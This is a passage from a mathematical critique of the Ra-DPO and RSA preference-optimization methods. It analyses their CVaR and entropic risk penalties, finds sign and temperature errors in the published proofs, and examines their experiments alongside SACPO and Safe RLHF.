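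CVaR lets the factor $\beta$ move outside and cancel. For this measure the formula simplifies to

$$S_\theta(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\text{average of the largest }\tau\text{ share of }\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(z\mid s_t)}\Big),$$

with shares weighted by the reference model's probabilities.

The CVaR formula in Zhang and colleagues' appendix averages the upper tail, which is the risk-averse choice for a loss but not for a reward. Putting $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ into it happens to yield the corrected term, so the change of convention between the main text and the appendix cancels the error in the proof. Implementing CVaR as the main text describes it, as a concave function of its argument, would instead give the last row of the table.

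Zhang and colleagues repeat the step in RSA, the safety extension, with a cost as the variable and a policy already trained for helpfulness in place of the reference model.

### A rare token, cut and raised

Suppose the reference model gives one token a probability of 1%. Training either lowers this probability to 0.1% or raises it to 10%, and rescales the other tokens' probabilities proportionally. The tail fraction is $\tau=5\%$, or $\mu=0.95$ in the notation of Zhang and colleagues.

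After the cut, $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ is $\log 10\approx2.303$ for the rare token and $\log(0.99/0.999)\approx-0.009$ for every other token. The forward KL is the average,

$$0.01\times2.303+0.99\times(-0.00905)=0.014.$$

The upper 5% consists of the rare token's 1% plus another 4% from the rest:

$$\frac{0.01\times2.303+0.04\times(-0.00905)}{0.05}=0.453.$$

After the raise, the rare token's value is $-2.303$ and the others' value is $\log(0.99/0.9)\approx0.095$. The rare token now ranks last, so the upper 5% contains only other tokens and averages 0.095.

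| Change to the 1% token | Forward KL | Upper-tail CVaR | Lower-tail CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.453 | $-0.009$ |
| Raised to 10% | 0.071 | 0.095 | $-0.384$ |

The forward KL penalty is about five times as large for the raise as for the cut, whereas the upper-tail CVaR penalty is almost five times as large for the cut as for the raise. Switching from KL to CVaR multiplies the penalty by 32 for the cut and by only 1.3 for the raise.

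The reason is that probabilities sum to one. As a token's probability approaches zero, its log ratio grows without limit. When a rare token gains probability, the other tokens share the loss, so each falls only a little. To be penalized as much as the tenfold cut, a raise would have to take the token from 1% to 37%.

So this tail mainly penalizes removing tokens that the reference model would produce. That suits Zhang and colleagues' stated aim of preserving the original model's abilities. But the penalty does not depend on what a token means, so it protects the 1% token whether that token begins a correct but unusual solution or a harmful answer. It also does little to stop training from making a harmful opening ten times as common.

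The lower-tail version would not work as a penalty on drift. It is 0 when the two models agree and falls to $-0.384$ when the rare token goes up to 10%. At $\tau=5\%$ it can go as low as $-\log 20$, about $-3$, for a policy that puts all its probability on tokens whose total probability under the reference model is 5%. Lowering it along a dispreferred response would therefore move the policy away from the reference model. The upper-tail version is never below the forward KL, because the average of the largest values is at least the average of all of them. It is therefore zero only when the two models agree.

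### Strength near the reference model

The two penalties also differ in how they grow as the policy starts to move away from the reference model. The table covers a position where the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the policy departs from that split by different amounts. The Rényi column corresponds to an entropic version of the term, which the next subsection derives.

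| Policy's probabilities | Forward KL | Rényi divergence of order 6 | Upper-tail CVaR, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% and 49.5% | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.010 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.105 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.51 | 1.47 | 1.61 |

The shift in the first row is a tenth of that in the second, which reduces forward KL by a factor of 100 and CVaR by a factor of about 10. Near the reference model, KL grows with the square of the shift, so it barely restrains the policy at first, whereas CVaR grows in proportion to the shift and restrains the policy from the first step.

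The CVaR term is at least as large as the KL term at every position, and tens or hundreds of times larger for small shifts. When Ra-DPO and TDPO are compared at the same weight $\alpha$, the Ra-DPO model may drift less simply because its penalty is stronger. TDPO with a larger $\alpha$ is the natural control.

The gradients also differ. In the forward KL, each token's log-probability is weighted by its reference probability. In the CVaR term, tokens outside the tail have no weight, and tokens inside it have up to $1/\tau$ times their reference probability. At $\tau=5\%$, the rare token after its tenfold cut has a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.01. The tokens in the tail can change between training steps, so the gradient can shift abruptly from some tokens to others.

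### An entropic family

With the entropic risk measure as Φ, the baseline that the advantage subtracts at each position has an exact form. Dividing out the $\beta$ as before, it is

$$B_k=\frac1k\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{kX(z)}\big],$$

and a token's score is $X-B_k$. The parameter $k$ here applies to log ratios. On the scale of rewards the parameter is $k/\beta$, since the entropic measure does not let a factor move outside unchanged. Because $e^{kX}=(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^k$, the expectation is a sum over the vocabulary:

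$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{kX(z)}\big]=\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)^{1-k}\,\pi_\theta(z)^{k}.$$

At $k=1$, the reference model drops out of the sum, leaving $\sum_z\pi_\theta(z)=1$. The logarithm of this sum is zero, so there is no baseline and the score is the plain log ratio, which gives DPO. This agrees with the soft Q-learning derivation by Rafailov and colleagues.

As $k$ approaches 0, the baseline becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[X]$, or minus the forward KL, which gives TDPO.

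For negative $k$, the baseline is

$$B_k=-\frac{1}{|k|}\log\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)^{1+|k|}\,\pi_\theta(z)^{-|k|}=-D_{1+|k|}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

where $D_a$ is the Rényi divergence of order $a$, a generalization of KL divergence:

$$D_a(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{a-1}\log\sum_z P(z)^a\,Q(z)^{1-a}.$$

The order controls how much weight the largest ratios of $P$ to $Q$ get. At order 1 the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence, and as the order grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. The same algebra covers values of $k$ between 0 and 1, where the order is $1-k$. So DPO, TDPO and the risk-averse entropic form of Ra-DPO all add the Rényi divergence of order $1-k$ to the log ratio at each position. The order is 0 for DPO, 1 for TDPO and above 1 for this form of Ra-DPO.

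The table gives the added divergence for the rare token in the previous example and the chance of B in the toy model, where $\beta=1$.

| $k$ | Order | 1% token cut to 0.1% | 1% token raised to 10% | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ (DPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| $0$ (TDPO) | 1 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 50% |
| $-1$ | 2 | 0.078 | 0.086 | 21% |
| $-5$ | 6 | 1.38 | 0.093 | 13% |
| $-\infty$ | $\infty$ | 2.30 | 0.095 | 12% |

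As $k$ falls from TDPO to the last row, the penalty for lowering the token's probability grows more than a hundredfold, while the penalty for raising it grows by a third. The two penalties are about equal near $k=-1$. Greater risk aversion in this family therefore mainly increases the penalty for dropping tokens that the reference model might have written.

The family also orders the methods in a way that isn't clear from their names. Ra-DPO starts from TDPO and moves further from DPO, so TDPO lies between the other two.

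A standard identity explains the order. For positive $k$, the entropic measure of a token's value equals the best result a helper could get by choosing the next-token probabilities, subject to a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. For negative $k$, it equals the worst result an opponent could force under a similar penalty. DPO thus values a prefix as if a helper will write the rest, TDPO as if the reference model will, and risk-averse Ra-DPO as if an opponent will. The trained policy actually writes the rest, and at the optimum it chooses better after B than the reference model does. Assuming an opponent therefore undervalues B, which is why B gets so little probability in the last rows.

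The baseline also sets the average score of a token drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[X-B_k]=D_{1-k}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The average score of a token from the reference model is negative for DPO, zero for TDPO and positive for the risk-averse versions. In a risk-averse version, an ordinary token from the reference model gets a positive score wherever the policy has drifted, because it did better than the pessimistic valuation. A longer response has more positions where this surplus can add up. This is consistent with the theory, since the same pessimism makes the value of the prompt start too low. But a trained network has to get the surplus right at every position to compare a long response with a short one correctly.

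Near the reference model, the members of the family differ only in strength, because for small shifts the Rényi divergence of order $a$ is approximately $a$ times the KL divergence. In the table of even splits, the divergence of order 6 is 6.0 times the KL at 50.5% and 5.8 times at 55%. So the entropic version with $k=-5$ is almost the same as TDPO with a penalty six times as strong, until the policy has moved far from the reference at some position. The difference in shape appears only where the policy has nearly eliminated a token.

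### The printed entropic formula

The factor $\beta$, which cancels for CVaR, changes the entropic version. Zhang and colleagues move it outside Φ as if the measure were proportional, but

$$\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{ERM}_k(\beta X)=\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta k}(X).$$

They use $\beta=0.1$ and set the entropic parameter to 5, 7 or 9. If a parameter of 5 applies directly to log ratios, it corresponds to 50 on the scale of rewards, which is close to a worst-case measure. A token with a reference probability of 1% would then dominate the calculation once its value fell about 0.09 below the others', a difference that corresponds to a preference of only 52% to 48% in the Bradley–Terry model.

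The sign is a more serious problem. The entropic formula in the appendix is $\frac1\mu\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\mu G}]$ with positive $\mu$. The definition of the sequential risk ratio puts $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ in the place of $G$, which gives

$$\frac1\mu\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}\Big)^{\mu}\Big]=\frac{\mu-1}{\mu}\,D_\mu\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

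The two models have changed places. This is a divergence from the policy to the reference model, and the largest terms come from tokens that training has made more likely. The usual formula for losses, $\frac1\mu\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\mu G}]$, gives the Rényi divergence of order $1+\mu$ that the corrected derivation calls for. At $\mu=5$, the two formulas and the appendix's CVaR treat the rare token as follows:

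| Term | Cut to 0.1% | Raised to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR as printed, $\tau=5\%$ | 0.453 | 0.095 |
| Entropic, usual formula for losses | 1.38 | 0.093 |
| Entropic, as printed | 0.007 | 1.38 |

Taken literally, the CVaR version of Ra-DPO heavily penalizes removing a token that the reference model would occasionally write, whereas the printed entropic formula heavily penalizes making such a token common. The printed entropic term also vanishes at $\mu=1$, so Ra-DPO would reduce to DPO at a setting that looks risk-averse.

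Either penalty could be useful, and someone worried that training will amplify a rare harmful opening might prefer the printed entropic formula. But that formula does not follow from risk aversion about the reward. Which penalty applies to a model trained with the entropic version depends on which formula the training code uses.

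## Ra-DPO's training loss and what its experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues train with two losses. Both have the form of TDPO's losses, with the sequential risk ratio $S_\theta$ in place of the sequential KL. Let $u$ be the margin that DPO uses and $\delta$ the difference between the two responses' risk ratios:

$$u=\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)],\qquad \delta=\beta\,[S_\theta(y_l)-S_\theta(y_w)].$$

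The derivation leads to Ra-DPO₁,

$$\mathcal{L}_{1}=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma(u-\delta),$$

and Ra-DPO₂ adds a weight and a stop-gradient, as TDPO₂ does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{2}=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(u-\alpha\beta\,[S_\theta(y_l)-\mathrm{sg}(S_\theta(y_w))]\big).$$

At $\alpha=0$, Ra-DPO₂ is plain DPO.

### One training step

For each batch of preference pairs, the trained model and the reference model process the preferred and rejected responses. The program then calculates the log-probability ratios, the two risk ratios and the loss, and updates the trained model. As in DPO, it samples no text and fits no reward model. It also computes none of the value functions from the derivation, and the risk measure requires only one calculation per position.

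Computing the risk ratio requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas DPO uses only the probability of the token that appears in the response. For CVaR, this means ranking roughly 50,000 tokens at every position, in texts of up to 512 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used four A100 GPUs for their runs but do not compare training times with DPO's.

### The gradient on winners and losers

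Differentiating the first loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_1=-\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta-u)\,(\nabla_\theta u-\nabla_\theta\delta)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(\delta-u)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have more influence. In the paper the factor is $\delta-u$, without the sigmoid. The difference is large:

| Margin $u-\delta$ | Correct weight | Printed weight |
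|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0.73 | 1 |
| $0$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| $1$ | 0.27 | $-1$ |

With the printed weight, training could not start, because $u$ and $\delta$ are both 0 while the two models agree. Pairs the model already ranked correctly would also push it in the wrong direction. The published algorithm differentiates the loss directly, so the error should not have affected the experiments.

The direction of the update is easier to see one position at a time. Take a position after the two responses have diverged, and let $y$ be the token that the response contains there. For CVaR, let $q(z)$ be the share of the tail that token $z$ occupies. It is zero outside the tail and at most $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\tau$ inside it. Writing $\mathbf{1}_y(z)$ for 1 if $z$ is $y$ and 0 otherwise, a training step changes the logit of each token $z$ in proportion to these amounts, times $\beta$ and the shared weight:

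| Loss | On the preferred response | On the dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\mathbf{1}_y(z)-\pi_\theta(z)$ | $\pi_\theta(z)-\mathbf{1}_y(z)$ |
| Ra-DPO₁ | $\mathbf{1}_y(z)-q(z)$ | $q(z)-\mathbf{1}_y(z)$ |
| Ra-DPO₂ | $\mathbf{1}_y(z)-\pi_\theta(z)$ | $\alpha q(z)+(1-\alpha)\pi_\theta(z)-\mathbf{1}_y(z)$ |

On the preferred response, DPO raises $y$ and lowers the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Ra-DPO₁ instead lowers only the tokens in the tail, which are the ones the policy has already lowered the most. Lowering them again keeps them in the tail, so the next step lowers them further. The loss therefore encourages drift along the preferred response. TDPO₁ also encourages drift, but it spreads the push over all tokens in proportion to their reference probabilities.

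The stop-gradient in Ra-DPO₂ removes this effect. The winner's gradient then has the same direction as in DPO, and $S_\theta(y_w)$ affects only the weight of the pair. Zhang and colleagues made the change for the same reason as Zeng and colleagues, to keep training stable. The change also means that Ra-DPO₂ does not directly penalize drift along the winner. The penalty on the loser has to limit drift in the whole model, which it can do because the same parameters produce both texts.

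On the dispreferred response, suppose that the reference model gives the loser's token a probability of 30%, that the policy has lowered it to 20%, and that the other tokens have gained proportionally. The tail covers the worst 5%, so this one token fills it and $q(y)=1$. The downward push on the token's logit is then:

| Loss | Push |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 |
| TDPO₂, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.75 |
| Ra-DPO₂, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.40 |
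| Ra-DPO₁ | 0 |

The push under Ra-DPO₁ is zero because the risk term rises by exactly as much as the log ratio falls. More generally, at such a position any token with a reference probability of at least $\tau$ has a combined score of zero or more, however far the policy lowers its probability. Ra-DPO₁ can therefore make a losing response's score negative only through tokens with a reference probability below $\tau$. This limits drift effectively, but it equally limits unlearning of a bad response made of ordinary words.

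Both responses start from the same prompt, so their risk terms at the first token are equal. In Ra-DPO₁ these terms cancel, leaving DPO's update with no extra penalty at that position. In Ra-DPO₂ the stop-gradient prevents the cancellation, so the penalty applies. This difference matters for safety because the first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses a request or complies with it.

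### Which tail, and how much of it

Zhang and colleagues tried values of 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for the risk parameter $\mu$ in the CVaR version. The strength of this version depends on whether $\mu$ is the share of outcomes outside the tail, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's convention, or the share inside it. A value of 0.95 means averaging the worst 5% of outcomes under the first definition and the worst 95% under the second.

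The definition in the appendix supports the first meaning. It is the threshold formula for CVaR, with the expectation multiplied by $1/(1-a)$, so CVaR at level $a$ is the average of the upper $1-a$ share of outcomes. However, Zhang and colleagues call the level a "risk-aversion level" there and write it as $\alpha$, which elsewhere is the weight in the loss. They never state that $\mu$ is this level.

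The example of a token with a reference probability of 1%, cut to 0.1%, shows how much is at stake. Its forward KL is 0.014, and its CVaR penalty is:

| $\mu$ | If $\mu$ is the share outside the tail | If $\mu$ is the share inside the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.453 | 0.015 |
| 0.99 | 2.303 | 0.014 |

Under the second meaning, all four settings would be nearly identical to TDPO, and 0.99 would be the least risk-averse of them instead of the most. That range would be a poor choice for studying risk aversion, so the first meaning is much more likely. Anyone reproducing the results should still check how the released code calculates the tail. The entropic version uses settings of 5, 7 and 9, and their sign in the code matters as much as their size.

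### Reward accuracy and drift

The first two sets of experiments track reward accuracy and sequential KL during training. Reward accuracy usually means the share of labeled pairs in which the model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred response. Sequential KL measures drift separately along the preferred and dispreferred responses.

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment on film reviews from the IMDb dataset, starting from GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on the same kind of text. They compared TDPO with Ra-DPO₁, using CVaR at the four settings above. Ra-DPO₁ had similar or higher reward accuracy and a lower sequential KL.

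The experiments on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, each first fine-tuned on the preferred responses to obtain the reference model. TDPO₂ and Ra-DPO₂ were then trained with $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The other settings, including a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, were the same for every method. The paper reports that Ra-DPO₂ "almost always" had higher reward accuracy and the lowest drift, and that its advantage in drift was clearest at small $\alpha$.

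The accuracy result is weak. Judging by the plots, final reward accuracy is between about 52% and 60% for every 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, across both methods and all values of $\alpha$, and between about 53% and 58% for the larger Pythia. Guessing gives 50%, so these models are not far from chance at ranking the pairs, and the methods differ by a few points at most. Ra-DPO₂ also had seven risk settings for each value of $\alpha$ where TDPO₂ had one, so its best run had many more chances to come out ahead.

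Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds only for the smaller Pythia at $\alpha=0.5$. They describe the reward accuracy in these runs as comparable to TDPO's but more stable, with a consistently low sequential KL. They make this claim for CVaR and for the entropic measure at 5, but not for the entropic settings of 7 and 9. The repeated runs therefore reproduced the single runs' reduction in drift but not their gain in accuracy.

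Drift may be lower simply because the CVaR penalty is stronger than the KL penalty at the same $\alpha$, since the measured drift is in the range where the two differ most. On the smaller Pythia at $\alpha=0.5$, the sequential KL stayed below about 0.8 per response. For a response of 100 tokens, that is less than 0.008 per token, comparable to moving an even split between two tokens to 55% and 45%. The CVaR of the worst 5% for that shift is about 20 times the KL.

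A comparison at equal strength would need TDPO runs with a much larger $\alpha$, but the sweep stops at 0.9, three times its lowest value. Plotting reward accuracy against drift for both methods, with TDPO's $\alpha$ going up to 10 or 20, would show whether Ra-DPO is more accurate at the same drift. The published experiments can't show this, but they do show that someone who wants less drift, by whatever means, can get it from Ra-DPO without much tuning.

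### AlpacaEval

Only the third experiment has the trained models generate text. It uses AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares each response with a baseline model's. Zhang and colleagues sampled from models trained on the Helpful and Harmless data, but they don't specify the Pythia size, $\alpha$ or $\mu$.

According to the results caption, the opponent is the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and both win rates are "evaluated based on" a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from the OpenAssistant project. This model was presumably the judge.

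| Method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO₂ | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Ra-DPO₁ | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| TDPO₁ | 51.9 | 53.0 |
| TDPO₂ | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| PPO | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| KTO | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| DPO | 51.1 | 44.7 |

The reported errors are 1.6 to 1.9 points in the first column and 0.4 to 0.6 points in the second.

(PPO here is an offline variant of the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and KTO is a method based on how people weigh gains and losses.)

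Every model in the table has a win rate above 50% against GPT-4 Turbo. It is very unlikely that a Pythia model with a few billion parameters really outperforms GPT-4 Turbo on general instructions, so a weak judge is the likelier explanation. A judge that chose winners at random on the 805 instructions would produce an average win rate of 50% with a standard error of 1.8 points, and the first column looks much like that. In that column, TDPO₂ scores a tenth of a point higher than Ra-DPO₂.

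Judges tend to favor longer answers, so the second column estimates what the win rate would be if the two responses were equally long. This correction produces nearly all of the difference between methods. DPO's win rate falls by 6.4 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its long responses, and Ra-DPO₂'s rises by 3.6. Ra-DPO₂'s lead over DPO therefore grows from 1 point to 11.

The 3.5-point lead over TDPO₂ is the best evidence in the table for the risk measure. It is large compared with the reported errors of half a point, but those errors are suspiciously small. The corrected rate comes from a statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the same noisy verdicts, and it can hardly be three times as reliable as those verdicts. The errors also don't cover variation between training runs, because there is no sign that any of these models was trained with more than one seed.

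### Drift, ability and harm

Reward accuracy and sequential KL both describe the probabilities that a model assigns to texts already in the dataset, so a model could score well on both and still write harmful responses. The Helpful and Harmless data includes pairs about harm, but Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy on those pairs separately.

AlpacaEval's judge compares the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, so a win rate of 55.7% would be compatible with almost any harm rate. The sampling temperature of 0.7 also makes unlikely tokens rarer than the model's own probabilities imply. For example, a token with a 1% probability and only one alternative comes up about 0.14% of the time. A tail measure is supposed to handle rare tokens, so this is an odd setting for testing one.

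Zhang and colleagues limit drift to preserve the model's abilities, but they did not test its reasoning or knowledge before and after training. They also measured drift only by its average, the KL, and not by the large changes to single tokens that CVaR penalizes. These two measurements would have fitted the stated aim better than the ones they reported.

The Ra-DPO paper cautions that the method may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content and detecting toxicity. Read literally, these tasks involve recognizing harmful text, but the reason given, that the method targets drift, applies equally to writing it. For safety, the paper recommends bringing risk measures into methods that represent harm as a separate cost, which would require training additional models.

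The NeurIPS version adds no experiments to the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, but it does defend staying close to the reference model even when that model is not "safe" or "correct." It argues that a safety method should teach a model to reject unsafe requests while preserving its reasoning, since a safe but incoherent response has little practical value. That is a fair reason to limit drift during safety training, but the model's safety still depends on the preference labels.

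In their later work on RSA, Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7B, with DPO and with Ra-DPO, using only labels for helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1 then judged the responses, including answers to 83 prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, with the starting model set at 1000. For helpfulness, Ra-DPO scored 1257 and DPO 1214. For harmlessness, Ra-DPO scored 983 and DPO 981, both slightly below the starting model. A 2-point gap corresponds to winning 50.3% of comparisons. The risk measure may have improved helpfulness, but it made no visible difference to harmlessness, which the labels did not cover.

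## Adding a separate measure of harm: risk-aware stepwise alignment

Training Alpaca-7B on helpfulness labels barely changed its harmlessness, with or without a risk measure. Risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA) adds a second set of labels, for harm, and trains the model in two steps, first for helpfulness and then for safety. Zhang and colleagues claim that RSA limits model drift and suppresses harmful behavior that is rare but severe.

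### A reward and a cost

The idea of scoring harm separately comes from *Safe RLHF* (2023), which fits two models to human judgments: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold. A Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward, and the algorithm adjusts it during training. Three rounds of this, starting from Alpaca-7B, produced Beaver v1, v2 and v3. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation set fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver v3.

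An expected cost averages over prompts and responses, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs using first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the trained policy may not exceed any given cost more often than a reference policy does.

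RSA also starts from the complaint that an expected cost ignores the tail, but it puts the risk measure inside the value functions. There is one recursion for the reward $R$ and one for the cost $C$:

$$Q^r(s_t,z)=R(s_t,z)+\Phi\big(V^r(s_{t+1})\big),\qquad Q^c(s_t,z)=C(s_t,z)+\Phi\big(V^c(s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $V^r$ and $V^c$ are the averages of $Q^r$ and $Q^c$ over the policy's choice of token. This is Ra-DPO's recursion twice over, and it needs the same repair, with $\Phi$ applied to the draw of the next token. The rest of this section assumes that repair.

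Zhang and colleagues define $\Phi$ as a risk measure of a cost to be minimized, but they require it to be concave, which makes it risk-seeking for a cost. Using the same $\Phi$ in the reward and cost recursions can't work either, because bad outcomes lie in the lower tail for rewards and the upper tail for costs. For RSA to be averse to harm, $\Phi$ in the cost recursion has to average the upper tail.

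### SACPO, the risk-neutral forerunner

RSA's two-step procedure comes from Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. Their method, SACPO, works with complete responses. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and a safety score $g(x,y)$, for which higher is safer, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[g(x,y)]\ge b.$$

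Suppose that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. A policy that refuses everything usually does. Then a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ exists for which the constrained problem has the same solution as the ordinary RLHF problem with reward $r+\lambda g$. An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the solution splits into two factors:

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r+\lambda g)/\beta}\;=\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}_{\propto\;\pi_r}\;e^{\lambda g/\beta}.$$

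The first factor is $\pi_r$, the optimal policy for DPO trained on helpfulness labels alone. The second has the same form, with $\pi_r$ as the reference policy, $g$ as the reward and $\beta/\lambda$ as the penalty strength. So one can run DPO on helpfulness labels, then on safety labels with the first model as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. In theory, this produces the same policy as a single joint optimization, and the order of the two steps does not matter.

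Real training only approximates this. Wachi and colleagues bound the loss in reward and the possible violation of the safety limit, but the bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with $2/\beta$ times the uncertainty in the estimated scores. At their $\beta$ of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a factor of about 22,000.

The experiments are more encouraging. With GPT-4 as judge, the table gives each model's win rate against Alpaca-7B:

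| Model | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness only | 79.2 | 49.0 |
| SACPO, $\beta/\lambda=0.1$ | 73.1 | 57.2 |
| SACPO, $\beta/\lambda=0.025$ | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| Beaver v1 | 59.6 | 69.2 |

SACPO at 0.025 beats Beaver v1 in both columns. Beaver v1 is the fair comparison because the later Beaver models had additional rounds of data. Wachi and colleagues report standard deviations of around one percentage point or less for nearly every model, but they calculated these by having GPT-4 score the same responses three times. The figures therefore include inconsistency in GPT-4's scoring but not variation between sampled responses.

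### The central theorem, line by line

RSA has a theorem that plays the same role for tokens. For a given $\lambda$, the proof maximizes, at each position,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[A^r(s_t,z)-\lambda A^c(s_t,z)\big]-(1+\lambda)\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)+\lambda\zeta_t,$$

where $A^r$ and $A^c$ are the advantages for reward and cost, computed for the reference model, and $\zeta_t$ is an allowance for cost at that position. The factor $1+\lambda$ arises because the cost constraint in RSA contains its own KL penalty. SACPO's constraint has none.

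The next table follows the two proofs. The first three rows give the factor that multiplies the reference model's probability. The last row gives the score one can recover from the trained model, up to terms that do not depend on the token or response.

| Step | SACPO | RSA as published | RSA, following its own first line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | $e^{(r+\lambda g)/\beta}$ | $e^{(Q^r-\lambda Q^c)/((1+\lambda)\beta)}$ | the same |
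| Part due to the first step | $e^{r/\beta}$ | $e^{Q^r/((1+\lambda)\beta)}$ | the same, but the first step produces $e^{Q^r/\beta}$ |
| Part left for the second step | $e^{\lambda g/\beta}$ | $e^{+\lambda Q^c/((1+\lambda)\beta)}$ | $e^{-\lambda Q^c/((1+\lambda)\beta)}$ |
| Score read off the model | $\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_r}$ | $Q^c=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_r}$ | $Q^c=-\beta'\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_r}$ |

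Here $\beta'=(1+\lambda)\beta/\lambda$.

The sign error is in the third row. The cost has a minus sign in the joint optimum, but the proof drops it when splitting the exponential, so the published theorem makes costly tokens more likely. For example, if the first-step policy gives equal probability to two tokens with costs 1 and 0, and $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the published formula gives the token with cost 1 a probability of 73% instead of the correct 27%.

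The sign error looks like a leftover from SACPO, where $g$ is a safety score and a plus sign is correct. RSA's proof of its loss also reverses the Bradley–Terry model, so that people prefer the response with the higher cost, and the two reversals cancel. If $c$ is read as a safety score in both places, the loss raises the probability of whichever response the labels mark as safer, as it should. The error therefore probably didn't harm the trained models, but the theorem is false as stated.

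The temperature problem is harder to explain away. The proof identifies $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q^r/((1+\lambda)\beta)}$ with the helpfulness-trained policy, but the objective for the first step has penalty strength $\beta$, so its optimum contains $e^{Q^r/\beta}$. Anyone who trains the first step at $\beta$ and the second at $\beta'$ ends up with

$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\Big[Q^r-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,Q^c\Big]\Big).$$

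The weight on the cost is now $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which stays below 1 however large $\lambda$ is. With $\lambda=9$, a token that adds 2 to the reward and 1.5 to the cost should score $2-13.5=-11.5$. Under the two-step recipe it scores $2-1.35=0.65$, so the policy favors it.

There are two ways to fix this. One is to train the first step with the stronger penalty $(1+\lambda)\beta$. The simpler one is to take the KL term out of the constraint, which brings back SACPO's temperature, $\beta/\lambda$. The experiments appear to use SACPO's version. Zhang and colleagues follow SACPO's settings, and the values they test, from 0.1 down to 0.01, are the ones that Wachi and colleagues used for $\beta/\lambda$. With $\beta=0.1$, RSA's own $\beta'$ would always be above 0.1. (A caption in the RSA paper labels these values $1/\beta'$, but harmlessness improves as they fall, which is how a temperature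 behaves.)

A third gap has no counterpart in SACPO. The theorem calculates a token's cost assuming that the *reference* model writes the rest of the response, while the proof of the loss assumes that the *helpfulness-trained* model does. Suppose a risky opening leads to harm half the time when the reference model continues it, and 90% of the time when the more compliant helpfulness-trained model does. Its expected cost is then 0.5 in the theorem and 0.9 in the loss. SACPO avoids this gap because it scores the safety of a finished response, and that score doesn't depend on which model wrote it. At the token level, the two steps no longer add up exactly to the joint optimum. However, 0.9 may well be the more sensible value, since the second step starts from the helpfulness-trained model.

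### The loss and its new anchor

The second step trains on pairs in which $y_w$ is the safer response:

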